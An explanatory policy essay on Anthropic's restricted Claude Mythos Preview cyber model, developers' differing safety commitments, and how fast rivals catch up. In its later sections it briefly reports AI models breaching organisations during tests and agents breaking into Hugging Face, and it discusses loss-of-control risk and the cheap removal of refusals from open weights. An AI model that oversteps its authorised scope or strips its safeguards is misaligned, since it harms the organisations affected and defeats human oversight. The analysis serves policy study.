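# Cyber-capable AI from developers with weaker safety commitments, and the case for equipping defenders early

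## What is the worry, and what does it have to do with equipping defenders?

On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It acted quickly because it expected other developers to follow. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

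On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, so by June 2027 at the latest, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. The forecast explains the partnership. If it is right, somebody less careful than Anthropic will be able to find the same software flaws, and defenders have until then to fix them. Withholding Anthropic's own model would keep software as safe as before only if nobody else were going to build one.

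The argument does not rest on trust in Anthropic, because outsiders can check most of its steps. That matters because Anthropic sells models, and claiming that a product is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that critics have often taken such warnings for a form of marketing. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

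### Flaws, exploits and safeguards

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to crash a machine, read private data or take control. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had no days to repair it. A patch is a changed version of the code that repairs the flaw. The maintainers write the patch, but users' machines remain vulnerable until the users install it.

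An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain control, data or access. Building one takes further work after someone has spotted the flaw, which has always slowed attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. Mythos Preview reduced that work. It combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work on Anthropic's own tests, say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to turn flaws into complete attacks concerned them more than the ability to find flaws, and that it was a primary motive for the limited release. Mythos-level capability means the ability to both find vulnerabilities and build working exploits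 with little human help.

The same skill serves attack and defence because the hard part of both is reading code and working out where it behaves differently from what its programmer intended. Exploits also have defensive uses. A working exploit proves that a reported flaw is serious, and security teams stage attacks on their own systems (penetration tests) to learn what an intruder could reach. Anthropic wrote in its technical post that Mythos Preview finds and exploits zero-days when a user directs it to, and that user could be an attacker or a defender. The company did not train the model specifically for this. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) describes the cyber skill as a by-product of making the model smarter and better at coding in general, so it would be hard to build a model that is very good at repairing code but bad at attacking it.

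Once flaws are found, defenders have much more work to do than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw that works. Defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every machine. By June, Anthropic was saying that the bottleneck in cybersecurity had shifted from finding flaws to doing this work.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed-weight model stays on the servers of its developer or of licensed hosts, and customers use it over the internet. To guard against misuse, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring and account bans. Classifiers and bans work only while the developer controls the machines. Bernardi,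 Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that small teams with access to the weights can remove trained refusals cheaply. A developer also cannot take back a release, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the resulting spread irreversible. Keeping the weights closed is not enough to prevent misuse either. In June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capability. A classifier has to stop attackers without blocking defenders who make nearly the same requests.

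### The argument, and what would refute it

A leading developer is a company whose models are the most capable at a given time. A trailing developer is a company or state programme that reaches the same capability later, and the lag is the number of months between the two. Defenders have a head start if they get the capability before others can get it without effective safeguards.

1. Mythos-level capability is dangerous in the hands of attackers.
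2. Other developers will reach it.
3. Some of them will guard it poorly, or use it for ends hostile to the defenders.
4. Defenders who get the capability first can do useful work before that happens.
5. Therefore leading developers should equip defenders now.

Some evidence of the danger comes from outside Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from its predecessors, in a field that was already improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations, and found the total 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The count doesn't directly measure attacks, however, and some of the rise may come from how hard these companies were looking,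 since they had just received a new tool for finding flaws. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that security experts disagreed in April over whether Mythos marked a break or an expected step in a bad trend. This premise would fail if the model's exploits turned out not to work against systems with ordinary defences, or if attackers had never been short of usable flaws, so that a larger supply changed little.

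The case that other developers will gain the same skill rests mainly on where it came from. If it came from general progress in coding, then every company trying to improve its coding model is also moving toward it, intentionally or not. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was seeing "similar results" with its own coding model, according to 80,000 Hours. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts the general lag of open-weight models at about eight months, based on past trends. Neither figure measures progress in building exploits. It would count against this premise if a series of trailing models matched the leaders at ordinary programming but stayed well short of Mythos Preview at exploitation for years, because that would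 suggest the skill depends on something rivals cannot easily copy.

Some developers will very likely guard the capability poorly, simply because there will be many of them. Bernardi and colleagues observe that decisions about safeguards grow more varied as more actors build advanced models, and that permissive jurisdictions will probably remain even if some countries make safeguards compulsory. They cite Mistral, a French developer that released some weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine moderation. The premise would be weaker if every developer to reach this level of capability restricted access as Anthropic did, or if someone invented safeguards that survive the release of weights. Hostile use is harder to rule out, because a developer can protect a model very well against strangers and still give it to its own government's hackers, and outsiders might not know.

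Whether defenders can do useful work in time depends on whether the lag before developers with weaker safety commitments catch up is longer than the time from finding a flaw to installing its patch. I would expect this to be the weakest part of the argument, except that the answer also depends on how many flaws there are, which nobody yet knows.

Stamos described two possibilities to Platformer. In the optimistic one, models are a single step past human ability, and the pool of flaws to find and fix is huge but finite. In the pessimistic one, every new model will reveal classes of flaw that nobody had imagined, and defenders will have to start again each time. The premise that a head start helps defenders would fail if most of the flaws found during it were still unpatched when trailing developers caught up. It would also fail if the lag were very short, so evidence that others are catching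 up quickly makes the worry more urgent but means that equipping defenders early would help less.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that early access do more good than the alternatives and that its drawbacks be acceptable. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, admit that it delays the wider benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Every additional recipient is also another place from which an attacker might steal access. If such programmes leaked the capability sooner than it would have spread anyway, the conclusion would fail even if all four premises were true.

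### The idea before Mythos

Pilz and colleagues set out this reasoning in 2023, before the model existed, in terms of the cost of training. The performance a developer gets for a given amount spent on computing rises over time, because chips get cheaper and better training methods need less computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and keep reaching new capabilities first (the performance effect).

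Pilz and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities, including the exploitation of software vulnerabilities, would probably appear first at the largest developers and then spread, and that in the meantime those developers could use their models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models could exploit them. However, they added that where performance has a ceiling, leaders approach it and smaller actors catch up. In cybersecurity, a ceiling might not be bad for defenders, because if the number of flaws is finite, they could eventually fix them all.

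Bernardi and colleagues asked what to do once controlling the technology itself becomes impractical. In their account, a capability is developed, spreads, is used, causes initial harm and then has a wider impact. Most policies for advanced AI act on the first two stages. As costs fall, these policies would have to cover smaller and smaller actors, perhaps one day individual citizens, which the researchers called impractical and undesirable. They therefore argued for "adaptation", which means reducing the damage from a capability while taking its spread as given. For attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples include backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, and using AI to detect and patch vulnerabilities. They also recommended that governments give AI companies incentives to provide defensive systems, and saw an opportunity in the possibility that widely available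 models will lag behind the leading ones.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gave that opportunity its best-known name, an "adaptation buffer", meaning a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues against the view that only strict and lasting control of access can prevent catastrophic misuse. Her main point is that such control has to hold back a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, however expensive the most advanced model becomes. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a similar comparison, in which nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

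Toner supports limited efforts to postpone the spread of a capability, and better forecasting, because both lengthen the buffer. She does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators could be too slow to change. Much of what she would do with the time, such as training operators and planning for recovery, does not involve AI, so the case for using the time does not by itself justify giving defenders the model.

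*Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed "differential access", which means shaping who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and by default restrict the riskiest to selected defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the report, recall that it proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all three of which became Glasswing partners eleven months later. Ee and Kraprayoon do not think Glasswing fulfils the plan. They argue that access alone does not help the hospitals and water utilities that lack the staff to use it, and that a head start is useless if defenders waste it.

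### Criminals, rival states and careless developers

People who warn about "other developers" may have quite different events in mind, and giving defenders early access helps more against some of these events than others.

Stamos was thinking of criminals who could download a model for free. He told Platformer that once open-weight models match the leaders at finding bugs, every ransomware gang (criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment) will be able to turn bugs into weapons at minimal cost and without leaving traces for the police. That would increase the number of capable attackers. Bernardi and colleagues add that terrorists and other small groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure, because they fear retaliation less. The numbered argument fits this danger best, because a developer's choice about release and safeguards makes a real difference here.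 A model's release is also public, so defenders can at least see when their time has run out.

A rival state with its own model does not have to wait for a public release, and it decides what the model will refuse. States have also carried out serious attacks without AI. Bernardi and colleagues mention attacks on the Ukrainian power grid and Iran's nuclear infrastructure. A Mythos-level model would probably help such an attacker more by making attacks faster and more numerous than by making them possible. Patches still help, but the state has no reason to announce when it has caught up, so defenders cannot tell how much of their head start is left. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and concludes that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A reader can accept all five steps above without accepting that conclusion.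 The difference between state and non-state attackers also matters for diplomacy. American and Chinese participants in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have explored whether their governments could coordinate against AI misuse by non-state actors, which endangers both countries. Neither government is likely to help the other defend against attacks that it carries out itself.

A careless developer may intend no harm and still lose control of a model, for example if the weights leak. Bernardi and colleagues recount that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. Such a leak gives criminals access to the model, just as an open release would. Good intentions offer limited protection. The public first learned of Mythos Preview because Anthropic had misconfigured its publishing system, which exposed a draft blog post but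 not the model.

The other possibility is that the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's rating of this risk for Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Toner expressly leaves such cases out of her argument, since societies have long experience of adapting to people misusing new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Patching a flaw stops a runaway model from exploiting it, just as it stops a human intruder. If the model belongs to a trailing developer, defenders have had the length of that developer's lag to patch. If it belongs to a leading developer, they have had no head start, because the danger begins when the company first runs the model, before any outside defender has used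 it.

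## How do the other developers differ in safety commitments and priorities?

The argument for equipping defenders depends on the assumption that some developers who reach Mythos-level capability will guard it poorly or turn it against the defenders. These are often called developers with different values, a phrase that covers four separate questions: how carefully a company tests and guards its models, whether it publishes their weights, whose interests it serves and whose orders it must obey, and what it does with the vulnerabilities its models find. A company can look good on one and bad on another. Z.ai, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models, publishes a record of the flaws it finds and also publishes its models' weights. Anthropic keeps its weights closed and has sold its models to the American military.

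### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral among them, along with one Chinese developer, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The signatories promised to define which risks they would find intolerable. According to MLex (2025), they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this. More Chinese companies joined just before the Paris summit, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

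Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic counterpart in December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They include Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek and the security firm 360. The companies promised to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses, and take suitable precautions with open-source projects. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories of either document.

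*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the wording of the Chinese commitments so similar to that of the Seoul commitments that Seoul probably inspired it directly. The main difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese commitments focus testing on general reasoning and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The Chinese commitments do not mention testing whether a model can attack other people's computers. Singer also notes that the alliance behind them works under the guidance of China's industry ministry and that its earlier recommendations became the basis for binding regulations. A Chinese pledge may therefore carry more weight than its voluntary form suggests, although it did not stop 360 from building a tool that its founder calls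 a weapon.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records which companies followed up their promises with a framework. The institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and had seven outside experts grade them.

| Developer | Overall grade | Published risk framework | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
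|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (US) | C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta (US) | D+ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba (China) | D- | No | No | Yes |
| xAI (US) | F | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | F | No | Yes | No |
| Moonshot (China) | Not graded | Not assessed | Not among first 16 | Not among first 17 |
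| 360 (China) | Not graded | Not assessed | Not among first 16 | Yes |

Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments without publishing the framework that those commitments call for. Even a published framework may not set a threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of cyber capability: giving attackers meaningful help and running whole operations alone. OpenAI also has two levels and requires a halt to development at the higher one. Meta uses scores on hacking challenges to decide how dangerous a model is. xAI lists a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure among the events it wants to prevent, but it sets numerical limits only for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, so its framework never requires it to conclude that a model has become too good at hacking.

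### What the grades measure

Risk assessment is the index domain most directly relevant to cyber capability. It covers whether companies test for dangerous abilities and let outsiders check the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in this domain, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it noted that the developer had reported no cyber benchmark results, so CAISI had to measure the model's hacking ability itself. For its next model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai published cyber scores and delayed releasing the weights to complete security checks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The index's evidence predates these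 changes, so Z.ai's grade may already be out of date.

The order changes in other domains. On current harms, which include how models behave on standard safety tests, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. The overall grade also covers many things that have little to do with software flaws, such as watermarks and whistleblower policies. It leaves out how well each company protects its weights from theft, which matters a great deal here. The Future of Life Institute says companies rarely disclose this, and that it has to take their official reports as true.

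An index that relies on public documents favors companies that publish a lot. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. But the company did not answer the institute's survey, and its objection to the grading does not explain why it has published no framework. Leading developers do not always volunteer information either. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to write the reports on Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

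### Open weights as a policy

Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral all release open-weight models. SC Media reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone run and modify it. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their most capable cyber models, but OpenAI has also released gpt-oss, an open-weight model less capable than its best. The two groups therefore differ mostly in how capable a model they are willing to release openly.

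A company can give away its weights and still care about safety. Z.ai argues that restricting the best tools to a few partners of closed-model companies leaves open-source maintainers and small security teams unprotected. Attackers can already study open code, so Z.ai says the world also needs "an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company has started a programme, Open Source Shield, to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to its models.

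Ee and Kraprayoon made a similar complaint about Glasswing, that it does little for organisations with few staff. Z.ai can also point to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails had stopped American models from helping. But attackers get the same model and can use it to look for vulnerabilities, which weakens Z.ai's case. Z.ai acknowledges that it cannot control what people do with the model once the weights are public. It also gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners first, which makes sense only if restricting access for a period has some benefit.

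Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that analysts see the Chinese preference for open weights partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards abroad.

### Governments and the view from Beijing

Chinese companies must submit public AI services to a government security review and register them before launch. Some of the state's requirements are political. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found that its answers matched about 26% of the test's Communist Party talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. CAISI is part of the US government, a rival of China's, and a model that repeats the party line about history doesn't necessarily help the party's hackers. Still, the result shows that the laws a developer works under can shape how its model behaves, and that the effect can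 vary with the language of the question.

The US government also gives orders to AI developers, and in June 2026 it made Anthropic suspend foreign access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. It lifted the order later that month. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The US government accuses leading Chinese firms of military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. Anthropic did refuse to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost a contract as a result. Yet when reporters asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system.

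From Beijing's point of view, Anthropic is the developer with hostile interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, made this case in a speech on 24 June. He said that a weapon able to change the balance between attack and defence "cannot be held only by others", according to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He was specifically worried about "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could scan Chinese software for flaws while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon".

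Zhou also argued that nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war because each deterred the other, and that China needs an equivalent deterrent in cyberspace, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. The comparison is weak because an enemy cannot easily disarm a nuclear arsenal, whereas a stock of secret software flaws shrinks whenever somebody patches one, and demonstrating it helps the other side find the flaws. A state that relied on such a deterrent would also have a reason to leave flaws unpatched in software that its own citizens use.

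Zhou's worry about one-way transparency doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison, and the US order in June gave it some support. Anthropic has concluded that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead, which is close to what Zhou fears. Zhou was also promoting a product, 360's Tulongfeng, which he presented alongside his speech and called China's version of Mythos. Reuters could not verify 360's claims about it.

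Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, gave a similar warning in September. Writing in the journal of the country's internet regulator, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that puts China's critical infrastructure at risk. Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, or discuss China's own hacking, which Beijing denies and Western researchers have repeatedly documented. Officials in both countries use the word "safety", but with partly different meanings. The first of the six AI risks Chen listed was the threat to political and ideological security.

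### What happens to the flaws they find

Anthropic gives Mythos to Glasswing partners so that they can repair their own software. Z.ai keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities, which listed 2,436 in 269 open-source projects when it launched in August, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. 360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Zhou described such tools as a strategic asset for both protecting infrastructure and gaining an advantage in attack, so outsiders have reason to ask who else learns of the flaws.

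Chinese law limits how developers in China can share software flaws with foreign defenders. Rules that took effect in September 2021 require companies that supply software or network equipment in China to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rules encourage, but do not require, people who find flaws in someone else's product to tell the ministry. Finders may tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but may not share unpublished details with other organisations or individuals abroad. On a plain reading, Z.ai may report a Linux flaw to the Linux maintainers, but could not share unpublished flaws with a foreign coalition like Glasswing.

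A company can be penalized for not reporting a flaw to the government even where the rules only encourage it. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging tool used in software worldwide. Chinese media then reported that the industry ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

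Whether Chinese intelligence uses these reports for attacks is disputed. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, traced how the ministry shares vulnerability reports with other bodies and found an office of the Ministry of State Security among the later recipients. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* of 2022 said that Chinese state hackers had begun using more zero-days and that the new reporting rules were a likely reason. The Chinese government says the rules are meant to get flaws fixed in an orderly way and to stop people from publishing them too early.

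The evidence that Chinese intelligence uses the reported flaws is circumstantial. Cary and Del Rosso show that a channel exists, and Microsoft shows that zero-days rose after the rules took effect, but neither traces a reported flaw to an attack. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations, but no general American law requires companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within days. If Chinese intelligence does read the reports, better AI tools would give it more of them, each before most users have installed a patch. Z.ai's public ledger cannot settle whether this happens, because it does not show whether the state learned of a flaw first.

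### Are the leaders the safer party?

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next models. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such commitments, and that the institute's reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts".

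Anthropic's change shows that worry about careless rivals can make the leading developers less careful. If a company will stop only when it is far enough ahead, each rival that catches up makes it less likely to stop. Less cautious developers can therefore lower the leaders' safety standards before they have built anything dangerous themselves.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In these cases the companies with the best grades were running their own models, and nobody had stolen weights or removed safeguards. Those grades are based on evidence collected before either company disclosed the breaches.

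People have also deliberately misused the leading developers' models. Martin describes a threat report in which Anthropic said a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product, and identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group did not need to wait for a Chinese company to release a model with weaker safeguards.

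These episodes don't show that trailing developers are as careful as the leaders. We know about the three breaches and the Hunan students because Anthropic investigated and published them, and a company that doesn't investigate would have no such incidents to report. The leaders also test for dangerous abilities more thoroughly than the others, as far as outsiders can tell. But the best overall grade in the index was a C+, and a lapse at a leading developer involves a more capable model than the same lapse at Mistral. It makes sense for defenders to use the leaders' models, but they also need protection from the leaders' mistakes.

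### How much nationality predicts

A company's nationality is a poor guide to how carefully it works. The three developers with failing grades come from the United States, China and France. The three highest grades all went to American or American-owned companies, but those companies also have some of the most capable models of the nine, so it is hard to separate the effect of country from that of being ahead. The trailing developers are a fairer comparison. On the institute's numerical scale, where an A is worth 4, Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek average 0.74. Six grades are too few to prove much, but they give no sign that Chinese companies are unusually careless. Z.ai's chief executive signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, and nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic,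 OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it.

A company's country predicts which government can give it orders and which laws apply when it finds a flaw. How much this matters to a defender depends partly on whether the model's weights are open. A hospital that runs one of Z.ai's GLM models on its own machines does not have to send Z.ai the flaws it finds, so Z.ai has fewer flaws to report under Chinese rules. If the hospital instead uses a closed model over the internet, it has to trust both the developer and the developer's government with what it finds.

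## How do developers behind the leaders catch up?

Anthropic says Mythos Preview's cyber skill grew out of general progress in coding and reasoning, so rivals can approach that skill without aiming for it. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's public description of its August 2026 model, similarly reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training.

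A developer behind the leaders can catch up by training a comparable model for less money, training an existing model further, training on the answers of a leader's model, using what others have published, or stealing a leader's weights. How long defenders have to prepare depends on which of these methods the developer uses.

### Cheaper training

Pilz and colleagues describe the falling cost of training with the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts it into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance, p. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a.

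They then imagine three developers with fixed budgets: a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. Suppose a model gains a skill, such as building exploits, once its performance passes a threshold. At first, none of the three can afford to train such a model. As training gets cheaper, the large investor reaches the threshold, then the medium-sized company and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor's models are far past it and may have gained further skills that nobody else's have.

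This is why Pilz and colleagues expect dangers to appear first at the leading developers. The order in which developers cross a threshold depends on how much performance each can afford, whether the skill is useful or harmful. Mythos Preview, which came from one of the best-funded developers, fits this prediction, but a single case is weak evidence.

The prediction has exceptions. Some specialised models need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did. Small developers have also beaten GPT-4 in niches such as finance, so a state that trained a model only for hacking might do better at hacking than its general position in AI suggests. A leader that tests its models badly could also release one with a dangerous skill without noticing.

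The three-developer example also assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Pilz and colleagues think that correcting these assumptions would widen the gap, because the largest investors have raised their spending fastest and keep many of their discoveries to themselves. The example's third assumption is that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Correcting that one would narrow the gap, because a follower that can download, query or steal somebody else's model does not have to wait for training to become cheap.

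### How long the delay lasts

The cost argument can be turned into a rough number of months. Suppose a leader trains a model today and a follower has 1/r of the computing that the leader used. If the computing needed for the same capability falls g-fold each year, then after t years the follower needs only 1/g^t of the original amount. It catches up when g^t = r, so the delay is

t = ln(r) / ln(g) years.

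The example below assumes r = 5. Companies do not publish the figures needed to calculate r for any particular pair. The nearest public figure compares countries. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of a little over 5. However, neither country puts all its chips into one model, and the ratio between two companies could be much smaller or larger.

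Estimates of g differ far more. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is about 3, based on models built between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. It combines many tests into a single capability score, C, and relates that score to the computing used in training, F, by the equation C = k·log(F) + b, where k measures how much extra computing helps and b the quality of the methods. It estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation used the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by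 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold fall, Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall, and Epoch AI gives an overall range of 1 to 50. If k is 1, training never gets cheaper, and a follower with a fixed budget never catches up by this route.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. It looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing so far, which is closer to what a follower does. For 2023 to 2025, the median rate of progress across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's weights for the different levels was about 60-fold. Both figures include post-training, the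 later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns to behave as its developer wants.

| Yearly fall in computing needed (g) | Delay if r = 5 | Delay if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months |

These delays are too uncertain to plan a patching programme around. The MIRI estimate of g for the coming year is about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. With r = 5, that interval gives delays ranging from less than 4 months to 28 months. The higher estimates of g may also be too high for this purpose, because developers increasingly tune their models to the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. Every estimate of g here comes from general tests, so a follower could match a leader's average score while remaining worse at exploits.

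The formula also leaves out growth in the follower's computing. If that grows h-fold a year, the delay shrinks to ln(r)/(ln(g) + ln(h)). With r = 5 and g = 6, a follower that doubles its computing every year catches up in about 8 months instead of 11. Doubling would be slow by the leaders' standards, since the computing behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Cheaper chips also help, but only modestly, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year.

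### More practice for an existing model

A developer does not always need to train a new model from scratch. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and improved on it within about two months with GLM-5.3. The company states that both models have the same base model, which is the product of pre-training, and that every gain came from post-training. Producing a base model is a large undertaking. Z.ai began training GLM-5 on 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), prioritizing code and reasoning early on (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, *GLM-5*, 2026).

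Z.ai gave the model a larger and more varied set of practice environments, which are simulated workspaces where it attempts a task and earns a reward for success. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one of them. The model was given a machine-learning engineer's workspace and had to find out why a training process had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was no worse. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them.

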